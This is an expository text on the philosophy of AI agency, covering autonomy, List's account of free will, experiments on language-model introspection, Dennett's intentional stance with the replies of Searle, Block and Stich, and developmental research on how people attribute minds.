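A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds its parts and its membrane, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad, and it moves itself towards the sugar. When a nurse looks after a patient, the patient benefits by his own standards, but he isn't acting, because the nurse is the source of what happens. Barandiaran and Almendros think that people also sustain themselves at a second level, through habits. For example, someone who sees herself as a philosopher struggles to write a good paper, and by writing it she remains a philosopher.

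According to Barandiaran and Almendros, ChatGPT fails the first condition because people build and maintain it, and its own activity doesn't sustain it. It fails the second because its goals come from a loss function, a measure of error that training reduces, and nothing is at stake for the system itself. As a symptom, they cite language models' failure to notice mistakes that the models can often identify when a user asks. This is weaker evidence now that many models check their reasoning before they answer. ChatGPT partly fails the third condition because it only responds to prompts, although adding memory, planning and tools makes the system more of a source of its own behaviour.

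Pointing to human upbringing doesn't answer this argument, since the bacterium inherited everything it has and still passes. Botelho and colleagues instead reply that a bacterium, like a program, just follows the forces that act on it, so the value of sugar lies in the observer's description. They add that even living things don't create the physical forces behind their lowest-level processes.

The conditions also seem too strict, because an immortal being that needed no upkeep would have no norms of this kind, yet it might weigh reasons and make decisions. They seem too lenient as well, because the bacterium meets all of them without deliberating, so a defender of the first-personal view would not accept it as an actor. To meet Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions, a builder would need a machine that maintains itself, which is a different project from improving a machine's planning.

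van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, starts from the ordinary idea that some things are up to an agent. She is responding to Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who count anything that initiates a change in its environment as an agent and accept that this includes earthquakes. An earthquake and a man named Jan both change their surroundings, but only Jan seems to have some control over how he does it.

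Van Lier's test case is the self-driving laboratory, an AI system that generates hypotheses, designs experiments and runs them on robotic equipment. It does work that only researchers used to do, so it seems autonomous compared with a machine that only carries out experiments. But the equipment limits which experiments it can run, and its makers have often decided in advance how it forms hypotheses. She says it could therefore be called high-level automation instead, and she doesn't choose between the two descriptions. She regards a chatbot and its user as a single collaborative agent in which the human supervises. To explain autonomy itself, she draws on the philosopher Edmund Husserl's notion of "indeterminate determinability", roughly the idea that something still open can become definite within limits.

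A delivery robot's choice of corridor is up to the robot, in the sense that nobody else settles it, but whether to deliver the parcel is not. Both are up to a human courier, although she might lose her job for refusing to deliver. A builder could leave more decisions to the robot, but would still need to explain what makes a choice up to a system whose program determines what it does next.

### List's conditions for free will

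List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, offers such an account. He proposes that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is an intentional agent, which can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. It has alternative possibilities, meaning different courses of action that it could take.
3. It has causal control, because its intentional states are what make the difference to its actions.

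List bases his argument for the first condition on explanation. Describing an AI system only by its algorithms may fail to capture what it can do, whereas describing it as an agent with beliefs and goals may explain its behaviour well. If it does, he takes this as evidence that the system really is an agent, just as physicists take the success of explanations that mention gravity as evidence that gravity exists. Describing the system by its algorithms doesn't rule out describing it as an agent, just as people explain how a person votes by her beliefs and aims even though she is also an assembly of cells.

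He then argues that anything that meets the first condition also meets the second. When we explain what an agent did, we assume that it had several options, evaluated them against its goals and chose one. But a deterministic program can only do one thing next.

List's solution is to distinguish two levels of description. A micro-state of the robot specifies everything in its memory and circuits. A macro-state is less detailed, such as "at the barrier, with a parcel due by noon and two other routes open", and many micro-states fit it. The actions possible in a macro-state are all the actions that the program selects in those micro-states. Each micro-state allows only one action, but if some lead to the west corridor and others to the stairs, the macro-state allows both. List holds that free will requires alternatives at the level of agency, which is the macro level.

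A spinning coin is open in the same sense, because "spinning in the air" is consistent with both heads and tails. List can exclude the coin only because nobody has good reason to explain it as an agent, so his second condition depends heavily on his first. Someone who believes in agent causation will also object that the robot's exact state had already settled its route. List would answer that the same may be true of people. He cites a survey in which almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers said free will is compatible with determinism.

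An intentional state must pass two tests to have causal control over an action. The system would not have performed the action without that state, and with it, the system would still have performed the action in similar circumstances. The delivery robot would not have taken the west corridor if it had not intended to deliver the parcel, and with that intention, it would still have taken it if the lights had been dimmer. The robot's exact micro-state is too detailed to pass the first test, since changing one irrelevant bit of memory would produce a different micro-state but the same trip.

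List doesn't attribute free will to a thermostat or a chess computer, because he thinks we can explain both at least as simply without mentioning choice. A chess computer just maps each position on the board to the next. In a note, however, he admits that specifying this mapping may require the program's objective function, the formula by which it scores moves, in which case the explanation may still involve the idea of choosing the best move. It is therefore uncertain which machines would have free will on his view, and he doesn't claim that any current AI system does.

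List's method relies on a modified version of the third-personal view. Dennett sometimes treats successful prediction from the intentional stance as what makes something an agent. List treats it only as evidence of agency, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, so an observer could be wrong about whether a system is an agent. Still, all of List's evidence is what an outside observer could gather. He calls free will a third-personal notion and consciousness a first-personal one, and he accepts that a philosophical zombie could have free will. A defender of the first-personal view will say that List has shown when it is reasonable to describe a system as choosing, but that the zombie still originates nothing in the sense that matters. List prefers thin definitions of agency that don't include consciousness, so the two sides disagree partly about what the word should cover.

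List also considers where an agent's goals come from. A judge can hold someone responsible for a crime even if that person didn't control everything that formed her character, and List sees no reason to require more of machines. He doesn't think it matters that many AI systems act only when prompted, and compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year.

List thinks that moral responsibility requires moral agency as well as free will, and that moral agency includes the capacity for moral thought. Great apes plausibly have free will without being morally responsible. So if a delivery robot can't think morally, the company that runs it couldn't escape blame for an accident by showing that the robot had freely chosen its route. Any responsibility has to lie with people, such as those who built the robot, deployed it or gave it the task. An AI system capable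 of moral thought might itself be a candidate for responsibility. List's conditions don't settle whether it would make sense to blame such a system if it experienced nothing.

### Whether language models can detect their own states

Baker held that a self-conscious being can recognise its thoughts as its own. Language models readily generate sentences about their thoughts, and researchers have tested whether some of these sentences depend on what is happening inside the model. They call this introspection, meaning access to one's current states that doesn't rely on observing one's outputs.

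Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which first appeared in 2025, tested versions of Anthropic's model Claude by putting a known state into the model and asking about it:

1. The experimenter finds a pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, such as garlic.
2. While the model processes a question, the experimenter adds this pattern to the activity in one of its layers, at a chosen strength.
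3. The question asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
4. In control trials, the experimenter asks the same question without injecting anything.

The versions Anthropic had released to the public almost never reported a thought when there was none. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had the most correct detections and no false positives. Models without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant had fairly high rates of false positives, and none of them made more correct identifications than false reports. Accurate reporting in this test therefore seems to depend on that training.

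Success also varies greatly between concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 of them, with 100 injections each, and found an average detection rate of 38.2 per cent. The model detected 55 concepts at least 90 per cent of the time and never detected 63. It did well on vivid concepts such as garlic and thunderstorms, but missed irony, karma and pillows. When it reported an injection, it named the right concept about 47 to 66 per cent of the time, depending on how easy the concept was to detect. There were no false positives when the prompt numbered the trials from 1 to 10, but some other numbers, such as "Trial 30", could lead the model to report thoughts that nobody had injected.

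The injection might disturb the model and make it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tested this by injecting concepts in the same way and asking questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In one setting, the injection shifted the model's scores towards "yes" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the control questions. Over all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the difference between the two shifts averaged −0.01, with a spread of 0.03, so the apparent detection in this experiment was just a general push towards "yes".

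That explanation doesn't seem to cover every case. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated Lindsey's test on two other model families, Qwen and Llama, and found substantial detection, with no false positives in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. It included further controls, mainly on Qwen, and in some of them injection made "yes" less likely relative to "no". But the models often reported an injection correctly and then named the wrong concept. They may be detecting that something is unusual without having access to what it is.

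Even when the model names the injected concept correctly, the evidence is ambiguous. Injecting the pattern for garlic probably makes the model more likely to produce the word "garlic", so once it has answered "yes", it may name the right concept without having identified anything.

The wording of the prompt can also outweigh the effect. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B was 75.2 per cent accurate at reporting whether there had been an injection under one set of instructions. When the prompt also included a document supporting the idea that models can introspect, accuracy fell to 37.9 per cent, largely because the model reported an injection in 97 per cent of the trials without one.

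Together, the experiments make it likely that some models have a limited and unreliable ability to detect changes in their own processing. This differs from a person's practical knowledge because the model is detecting a concept that an experimenter injected, not something it is intentionally doing. The ability would give a model part of what Baker meant by self-consciousness only if detecting a state were the same as recognising it as one's own. She would probably say the model is scanning a system that happens to be itself.

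### Why neither reports nor a workspace would show experience

A delivery robot can use a voltage sensor to report that its battery is low. The report is accurate and depends on the robot's internal state, but few people would conclude that the robot feels tired. A successful introspection test shows the same kind of dependence in a more complicated system, but the result would be the same whether or not there is something it is like to be in the detected state.

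A machine's sincere-sounding descriptions of feelings are weak evidence that it has any, because training can explain the descriptions. Baker similarly wrote that a machine's producing the word "pain" is no evidence that it has feelings. Botelho and colleagues add that the value of a test can depend on how a system came to pass it. Some animals touch a mark on their own bodies that they can see only in a mirror, and some researchers take this as evidence of self-awareness. The same behavior would be weak evidence in a robot if a programmer had written the instruction to touch the mark. Developers have similarly trained language models in how to talk about themselves, so a model's denial that it has experiences is also poor evidence that it has none.

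Researchers can avoid relying on reports by looking at how a model is organised. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a workspace-like structure in a language model. The idea of a workspace comes from global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's proposed explanation of human consciousness. On this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once, and information becomes conscious when a central workspace makes it available to all of them. The person can then report it, remember it and use it in planning.

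A workspace could be useful to a builder whether or not it involves experience. The delivery robot's planner, speech system and memory could all use the information that the corridor is shut. Inferring experience from such a structure requires assuming that global workspace theory is true, that it applies to machines as well as brains, and that the structure in the model resembles a human workspace in the respects that matter. Even the first assumption is controversial. A philosophical zombie, physically identical to a person but without experience, would also have a workspace, so the theory may explain how people can use and report certain information but not why having it feels like anything.

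## Predicting a system by attributing beliefs and desires

The third-personal view leaves experience aside and concerns only how well an observer can predict a system. Dennett gave the fullest account of how to do this by attributing beliefs and desires, and he introduced the method with the example of a chess-playing computer.

### One chess program, predicted three ways

Suppose you are playing against a chess program and have left a knight where the program can take it. If it does, you will win one of its rooks a few moves later. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting the program's move.

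To predict the computer's reply from the physical stance, you would find out the state of every circuit and use the laws of physics to trace the effects of your move. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to do it. People mostly use the physical stance to predict breakdowns, such as a computer not answering because it is unplugged or under water.

From the design stance, you would ignore the circuits and work from the program. The program might try every legal move, look three moves ahead, count three points for a knight and five for a rook, and select the move with the best total. You could do the same sums on paper, and your prediction would be right unless the machine broke down. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

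From the intentional stance, you would ignore the program too, and ask what a player who wanted to win and could see the board would do. Such a player wouldn't give up a rook for a knight, so you predict that the program won't take your knight. You can do this in a few seconds, but you have to assume that the program plays well. If you would win the rook on the fourth move and the program looks only three moves ahead, it will take the knight. You could predict that mistake from the design stance.

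| Stance | What the observer needs to know | What the observer assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The system's physical state and the laws of nature | Nothing about purpose or design | There is too much to calculate |
| Design | How the system is meant to work | It works as designed | The system breaks down |
| Intentional | The system's goals and information | It does what is rational, given these | The design has a weakness, or no option is clearly best |

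The intentional stance can be useful even when it doesn't pick out a single chess move. Dennett (1981) estimates in *True Believers* that in a typical position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit. An observer can also change stances without contradiction, for example by treating the chess machine as an opponent during the game and as a set of circuits when it needs repair.

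### The intentional stance as a procedure

Dennett sets out the intentional stance in steps that anyone can follow:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Work out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do, and predict that it will do this.

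A mouse can see a cat at the left hole and cheese at the right hole. It ought to believe that both are there, and it ought to want to eat and to stay alive. You therefore predict that it will go right, without knowing anything about how mice behave in mazes.

In the second step, Dennett's main rule is to attribute belief in all the truths that matter to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. This rule attributes slightly too many beliefs, because people forget things, and it leaves out false ones. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as that someone trustworthy told the person something untrue. In the third step, Dennett starts with basic desires such as survival, food and comfort, then adds desires for whatever the system believes is the best means to them. He assumes perfect rationality at first and lowers the estimate when the system's behaviour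 requires it.

The steps depend on one another, which makes it easy to explain away a failed prediction. We can infer that a man standing under a tree believes it is raining only if we assume that he wants to stay dry. If the delivery robot drives into a barrier, you could conclude that it didn't detect the barrier or that it wanted to hit it. Dennett accepts this circularity, and bases the attributions on the system's needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that evolution or a designer has built it well. When people surprise us, we first suppose that they lacked some information or had different priorities, and only later doubt their rationality. As exceptions accumulate, predictions become harder to make, and we switch to the design stance. So the procedure can fail, although no rule determines when an observer must give it up.

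Even a successful prediction reveals little about how a system works. Dennett was willing to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians to multiply seven by five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. He could predict this because mathematicians are good at arithmetic and want to get it right, but the same prediction would hold for competent Martians. He therefore called intentional explanation "vacuous as psychology", since it assumes the rationality that psychologists want to explain. A theorist who describes one part of the brain as sending a message to another takes out what Dennett called a loan of intelligence, because something has to understand the message. The theorist must still find a mechanism that does the job without understanding anything.

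### Beliefs about beliefs

Dennett also graded intentional systems. According to his definitions, which *Agents as Intentional Systems* quotes, a first-order system has beliefs and desires but none about beliefs and desires. A second-order system also has beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires, whether its own or those of others. The series continues upwards:

- **First order:** a chess program believes that your knight is undefended and wants to win.
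- **Second order:** the program believes that you want to exchange a knight for a bishop.
- **Third order:** a player wants you to believe that she wants to attack your king, when she is really after your queen.

Attributing higher-order beliefs and desires to a system makes sense only if doing so improves predictions. If a chess program avoids exchanging a knight for a bishop only because the resulting position scores badly, a first-order description predicts this as well as a second-order one. The second-order description becomes useful if the program avoids the exchange against you but offers it to opponents who have tended to refuse it.

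### McCarthy's conditions

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person (*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, 1979). He considered it useful if it helps someone understand how the machine is built, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

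Ascribing beliefs to a system may be legitimate without being very useful. McCarthy ascribed three beliefs to a simple thermostat (that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. The thermostat has no beliefs about anything else, such as the weather, or about its own beliefs. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he defended doing so partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy.

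He found the vocabulary more useful for tracing faults. When it was too hot upstairs in his house, he could ask whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither did; the cause was a stuck valve. If a shared computer refuses to run someone's program, it may "believe" that the user has exhausted his quota, and a technician can often test this idea while knowing little about the code.

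McCarthy thought ascribing beliefs could help even someone with the complete program. A simulation might be a billion times too slow, and the program's current state might be impossible to observe directly. Ascribing beliefs could also support general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations would establish.

McCarthy judged a set of ascribed beliefs by whether it was reasonably consistent, included the obvious consequences of its members, changed sensibly with new observations and explained the system's behaviour as a pursuit of goals. He preferred to ascribe as few beliefs as possible, and so ascribed none to stones. More than one set could meet these criteria, but he compared the task to solving a cryptogram, which very rarely has two different solutions unless the message is short. A thermostat does so little that it resembles a very short message, so McCarthy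 could not say whether it was better to ascribe three beliefs to it or just two, one about the actual temperature and one about the right temperature.

### Shoham's light switch

Shoham, who designed AGENT-0, noticed that we can coherently take the intentional stance toward a light switch. On this description, the switch is a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to, and we flick it to communicate our desires. Shoham says, in a passage quoted in *Agents as Intentional Systems*, that this "does not buy us anything", because we understand the mechanism well enough to have a simpler description, in which current flows when the switch is in one position and not the other.

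Dennett made the same point about the lectern he was speaking from. He supposed that it might believe it stood at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to stay there. This predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone in the room already expected that, and Dennett had chosen the belief and the desire to fit. People's readiness to see minds in things is therefore not evidence that the intentional stance helps predict their behaviour.

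*Agents as Intentional Systems* concludes that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. This excludes the switch and the lectern, but it makes agency depend on what the observer knows. A visitor watching the delivery robot can best predict it by attributing beliefs and desires to it. An engineer who knows the route planner well may predict it better from the design stance. If "simplest" means the simplest description that the observer can use, the robot is an agent for the visitor but not for the engineer, and it would stop being an agent for the visitor if they learned enough about the planner from a manual.

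In 1971 Dennett accepted some of this, writing that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. Ten years later he wanted to discourage the idea that something could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. He held that observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it would work is an objective fact.

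The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a difficulty by imagining Martians who could predict human beings particle by particle. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer doesn't need it to predict a thermostat. Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they can predict how his fingers will move on the telephone. But the market would have reacted the same way if he had used different movements to place the order, or if someone else had placed it. Unless the Martians recognise what all these movements have in common, they don't understand why the differences don't matter.

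Dennett then imagined a contest between a Martian and a human, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating every turn and near collision of the drive, and can't understand how the human did it with so little information.

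On this later view, an observer's ignorance can make her wrong about whether something is an agent, but it doesn't change whether it is one. The manufacturer's manual, for example, wouldn't affect whether the robot is an agent. But nobody can check every possible description of a complicated system, so any claim that the intentional description is the simplest is provisional.

### Whether the patterns are real

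If beliefs are just what an observer attributes in order to make predictions, they may seem to be useful fictions. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answers this charge by comparing beliefs with centres of gravity. An engineer can use a lorry's centre of gravity to work out when the lorry will tip over, even though nobody could find it by cutting the lorry open. Dennett contrasts this with an equally well-defined but useless point, the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he has ever lost.

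Dennett then gives a test for when a pattern is real. He holds that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than an item-by-item list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". In a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, for example, each row might alternate between ten black dots and ten white ones, which makes five black bars, but with a few dots in the wrong colour. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, it takes fewer bits to send the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of the 900 dots, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the list of exceptions takes 90 bits. If there are so many errors that no description is shorter than 900 bits, the pattern no longer exists.

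Dennett extends the idea to belief using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns or stays on, and any other cell turns or stays off. In principle, one can build a general-purpose computer out of these cells, and therefore a chess player, though it might need about ten trillion of them. None of the cells would be a belief, just as none of the lorry's parts is its centre of gravity. An observer who knew only the rule would have to update all the cells through hundreds of thousands of steps to predict the next chess move. An observer who realised that the cells were playing chess could just look for the best move. She would sometimes be wrong, but she would do far less calculation.

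Two people can find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on the next dot with a simple rule and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule and makes fewer. Both get rich, and there may be no reason to call either of them wrong. Dennett accepts that two attributions of belief may sometimes fit a person equally well in the same way, with no further fact to decide between them.

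The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them. Dennett replied that many small processes shaped by selection could together produce the order we see in behaviour, without any of them containing a copy of that order.

Dennett's test is a good answer to the charge that beliefs are fictions, since people wouldn't keep winning bets by relying on a mere fiction. It is less clear that the test lets beliefs cause actions, as people ordinarily think they do. If the courier takes the stairs because she believes that the lift is broken, her belief seems to be part of what made her do it, and it is odd to say that a pattern in her behaviour produced that behaviour. A defender could use List's account of causal control to say that the belief caused the action if she would not have taken the stairs without it.

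Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account commits him to realism, and proposes a stricter criterion based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. He argues that in genuine cases a short program can do the interpreting. Someone with a long enough code book could interpret the vibrations in a rock as a game of chess, but the game would come entirely from the code book.

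### Searle on original and derived meaning

Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a story that Searle told in 1983. He asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy listed three: that the room is too hot, that it is too cold, and that it is just right. Searle called this his favourite exaggerated claim about computers.

Searle's objection concerns intentionality, which in philosophy means being about something. The word "coffee" on a shopping list is about coffee only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. The shopper's thought about coffee doesn't need anyone to interpret it, so its intentionality is original. Searle thought that a machine's states are like the ink on the list. In his Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for matching Chinese symbols and hands out sensible answers without understanding them, while people outside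 give the symbols their meaning.

Dennett's thermostat example is the best reply. Dennett concedes that a simple thermostat hardly has beliefs about heat, because the same state would control the water level if someone connected the device to a water tank. But the device could also be given a camera that recognises shivering people, a microphone so that they can complain, enough geography to infer that a room in Winnipeg is probably cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs it could do without being reorganised internally, until only one interpretation of its states is practicable. Dennett finds no "magic moment" at which real representation begins. He adds that human beliefs also depend on connections with the world. Your belief is about the boiler in your own cellar, rather than an identical one on a duplicate Earth, because you are connected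 to yours.

Dennett's account of the improved thermostat explains how a machine's states could come to fit only one subject without anyone deciding what they mean, but it doesn't show that they mean anything to the machine. Searle tied original intentionality to consciousness, so he could accept all of that account and still deny that the thermostat believes anything. His objection will persuade people who already accept this link between intentionality and consciousness as part of the first-personal view, but it gives others little reason to accept it.

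### Block's table of answers

Ned Block objects in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do and would do, while only one is intelligent. The difference would lie in how they process information, so the objection doesn't depend on consciousness.

Block's example is a machine that holds typed conversations. Its programmers have written and stored every possible conversation of up to an hour in which the machine's side is sensible. Whenever someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would always have a sensible reply, but all the intelligence in its answers would be the programmers'. Block doesn't conclude that intelligent beings must work as humans do, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because their psychological mechanisms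 differed from ours. His argument needs only one kind of processing that produces sensible conversation and is plainly not intelligent.

One reply is that nobody could build the machine. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) argues that no memorising machine could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typing messages to both. A rough calculation makes this plausible. If the judge sends 20 messages and chooses each from only 1,000 possibilities, the machine's table must cover 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. A real machine that could converse well for an hour would need a more compact way to produce its answers.

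Block can grant all this, because his argument is about what is possible in principle. The intentional stance would predict his machine very well, so the machine seems to count as a believer by Dennett's criterion. Dennett's supporters could accept that consequence. They could also reply that an observer of the machine is really predicting its programmers, but then behaviour would no longer be enough for belief, because its origin would matter too. Block's machine is therefore a serious problem for anyone who defines belief by predictability alone. It is a much smaller problem for List's version, on which successful prediction is only evidence of agency, because the table would have to be so large that we will never encounter such a machine.

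### Stich on bad reasoning

Stephen Stich doubted that a method based on ideal rationality could account for the beliefs people actually have. Suppose the courier knows that all parcels for the third floor are due by noon and that this parcel is for the third floor, but she plans to deliver it at two. No perfectly rational agent would hold those beliefs and make that plan, so the method gives no clear answer about what she believes. Her colleagues can easily describe her state of mind by saying that she hasn't connected the two facts.

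Dennett replies that the observer assumes perfect rationality only as a starting point. He thinks that in some cases of confusion or self-deception, there is no fact about exactly which beliefs the person has. He tells of a man who telephoned a biologist from a bar to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds, and swore when he heard that they aren't. Dennett thinks we would need some backstory before accepting that anyone really believed rabbits are birds.

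Stich could answer that the predictions then depend mainly on the adjustments. The colleagues understand the courier's mistake because they know how people get distracted, which is knowledge about human minds and not about rationality. That seems right about mistakes. But they recognise her plan as a mistake only by comparing it with what she ought to have concluded, and most of their predictions about her need no adjustment. For instance, they expect her to use the door rather than the window and to avoid stepping in wet paint.

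Stich also argued in 1983 that a mature science of the mind might have no use for beliefs. Dennett answered by separating two claims. He regarded it as confirmed beyond doubt that attributing beliefs and desires captures a real pattern in what people do. He considered it a good hypothesis, though possibly false, that the brain contains a matching pattern of sentence-like structures. If neuroscientists never find such structures, that would count against Fodor's realism, but the pattern in behaviour would remain.

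### What the builder has to achieve

On this view, someone building an agent can use any mechanism, as long as the resulting behaviour is coherent under some assignment of beliefs and desires.

Coherence is still a demanding requirement, because a single assignment of beliefs and desires has to work across many situations. Suppose an engineer says that the delivery robot wants to get its parcel to Ms Lee by noon and believes that she is on the third floor. The robot should then take another route if the lift fails, go to the second floor if someone tells it that she has moved, and ignore a message about a different Ms Lee. If it only ever turns round at barriers, it is better to describe it that way, and the robot is closer to Shoham's switch. If the engineer has to invent a new desire for every situation, she is treating the robot as Dennett treated his lectern. Researchers have since proposed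 formal measures of how much an intentional description adds.

The builder can use the intentional description as a specification. Dennett thought that AI researchers already worked this way, starting with a problem such as how to get a computer to consider the right information and ending with a design that solves it. The specification assumes intelligence that the running mechanism then has to supply, which Dennett described as taking out a loan and repaying it. The intentional view does not restrict the choice of mechanism, but practical limits do. Dennett pointed out that ten per cent more inputs, or ten per cent more words to recognise, can make a system many times more complex inside, so a versatile machine probably needs a compact way of representing its surroundings.

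A builder also can't infer a machine's mechanism from successful predictions of its behavior, and this matters when the machine moves somewhere new. If a robot learned to deliver parcels in an office where only the recipient ever had a light on, it might have learned to head for the lit room. People there could predict its behavior perfectly by assuming it wants to reach the recipient. In a building where the lights stay on all day, it would deliver parcels to empty rooms.

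## Why people see minds in other people, robots and chatbots

Dennett set out the intentional stance as a procedure, but people begin attributing beliefs and desires in early childhood without being taught it. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute mental states to others and use those states to predict what others will do. Research on how this ability develops helps explain why people also see minds in moving shapes, robots and chatbots.

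### Four mechanisms and a hidden toy

In 1994, the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen proposed that theory of mind depends on four mechanisms that develop during the first four years of life. *Empathizing* (Chakrabarti and Baron-Cohen, 2006) describes each mechanism's inputs and outputs.

Suppose a father puts his four-year-old daughter's toy rabbit in a drawer and goes out. While he is away, her brother hides it in a basket. When the father comes back, the girl watches him look for the rabbit. He walks towards the drawer and looks at it.

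| Mechanism | Input | Output in this scene | Age at which it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionality detector | Movement that seems to start by itself | "Dad wants to get to the drawer" | From the first 9 months |
| Eye-direction detector | Eyes, or shapes like eyes | "Dad sees the drawer" | From the first 9 months |
| Shared-attention mechanism | The outputs of both detectors, and what the girl sees herself | "Dad sees that I see the drawer" | From 9 to 14 months |
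| Theory-of-mind mechanism | The outputs of the shared-attention mechanism | "Dad thinks the rabbit is in the drawer" | From 2 to 4 years |

The two detectors produce simple representations that link an agent to something it wants or sees. The shared-attention mechanism puts one of these inside another. For example, it puts "I see the drawer" inside "Dad sees", so the girl can register that she and her father are attending to the same thing. Children who can do this begin to point things out to other people and check where others are looking.

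Unlike these three outputs, the theory-of-mind mechanism can explain why her father is going to the wrong place. It represents attitudes towards propositions, such as thinking, knowing or pretending that something is so. It can be true that her father thinks the rabbit is in the drawer even though the rabbit isn't there. The mechanism also connects mental states by rules, such as that people know about events they have seen. Her father didn't see the rabbit move, so the girl can predict that he will open the drawer. A one-year-old watching might follow his gaze to the drawer but couldn't work out that he is mistaken.

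Baron-Cohen separated the mechanisms because some children have one without another. Children born blind can't use the eye-direction detector, but they can learn to share attention through touch and hearing, and later to understand beliefs. Autistic children seemed able to represent seeing and wanting, but were late to share attention and to understand false beliefs.

In 2005, he added two more mechanisms, because the observer in the original model works out what others think but has no feelings about it. An emotion detector produces representations such as "Mum is unhappy". An empathising system then triggers a suitable feeling in the observer, such as being sorry that Mum is unhappy, which usually motivates the observer to help. Chakrabarti and Baron-Cohen use these additions to distinguish autism from psychopathy. On their account, a psychopath can recognise someone's pain and exploit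 their beliefs without caring about either.

### Triangles that fight

The intentionality detector is supposed to respond to movement even when the moving object doesn't look alive. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, had already tested how people interpret such movement. They made a film of about two and a half minutes by moving cardboard shapes a little between exposures. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door.

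Heider and Simmel showed the film to 34 undergraduate women and asked them only to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly as people but in two cases as birds. Nineteen wrote a connected story. The other woman first described a "large solid triangle" entering a rectangle, but was calling the triangle "he" by the end of her report.

They told a second group of 36 to interpret the movements as the actions of people. Of these, 35 described the large triangle in words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", and half the group said that two men were fighting over a woman. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories differed much more. The second group's agreement therefore seems to depend on how the shapes moved, and can't come only from the instruction to see people.

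Modern repeats support the basic finding. In *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, 66 people watched some of 32 new videos with various plots and attributed social meaning to the shapes without prompting. But some people did this much more than others, and it was more common with some videos.

According to *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, some researchers regard self-propelled motion as an ambiguous sign of life, whereas shapes that interact lead people to attribute intentions and emotions to them. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution* describes a common test in which two triangles bounce about at random, move together towards a goal, or act out a more complex social scene. The number of words people use for intentions varies with the type of movement. So Baron-Cohen's intentionality detector probably needs more input than self-propelled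 motion.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses the psychologist Justin Barrett's suggestion that people detect agents so readily for an evolutionary reason. Mistaking a bush moving in the wind for a predator does little harm, but failing to recognize a real predator can be fatal. If Barrett is right, it is normal for people to detect agents that aren't there. The idea is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can observe the conditions in which the tendency evolved.

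### Where Sally will look

People can call a triangle angry while only loosely attributing feelings to it. A stricter test of theory of mind is whether someone can predict how another person will act on a belief that the predictor knows is false. The best-known test of this kind, in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), adapts a puppet story by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner.

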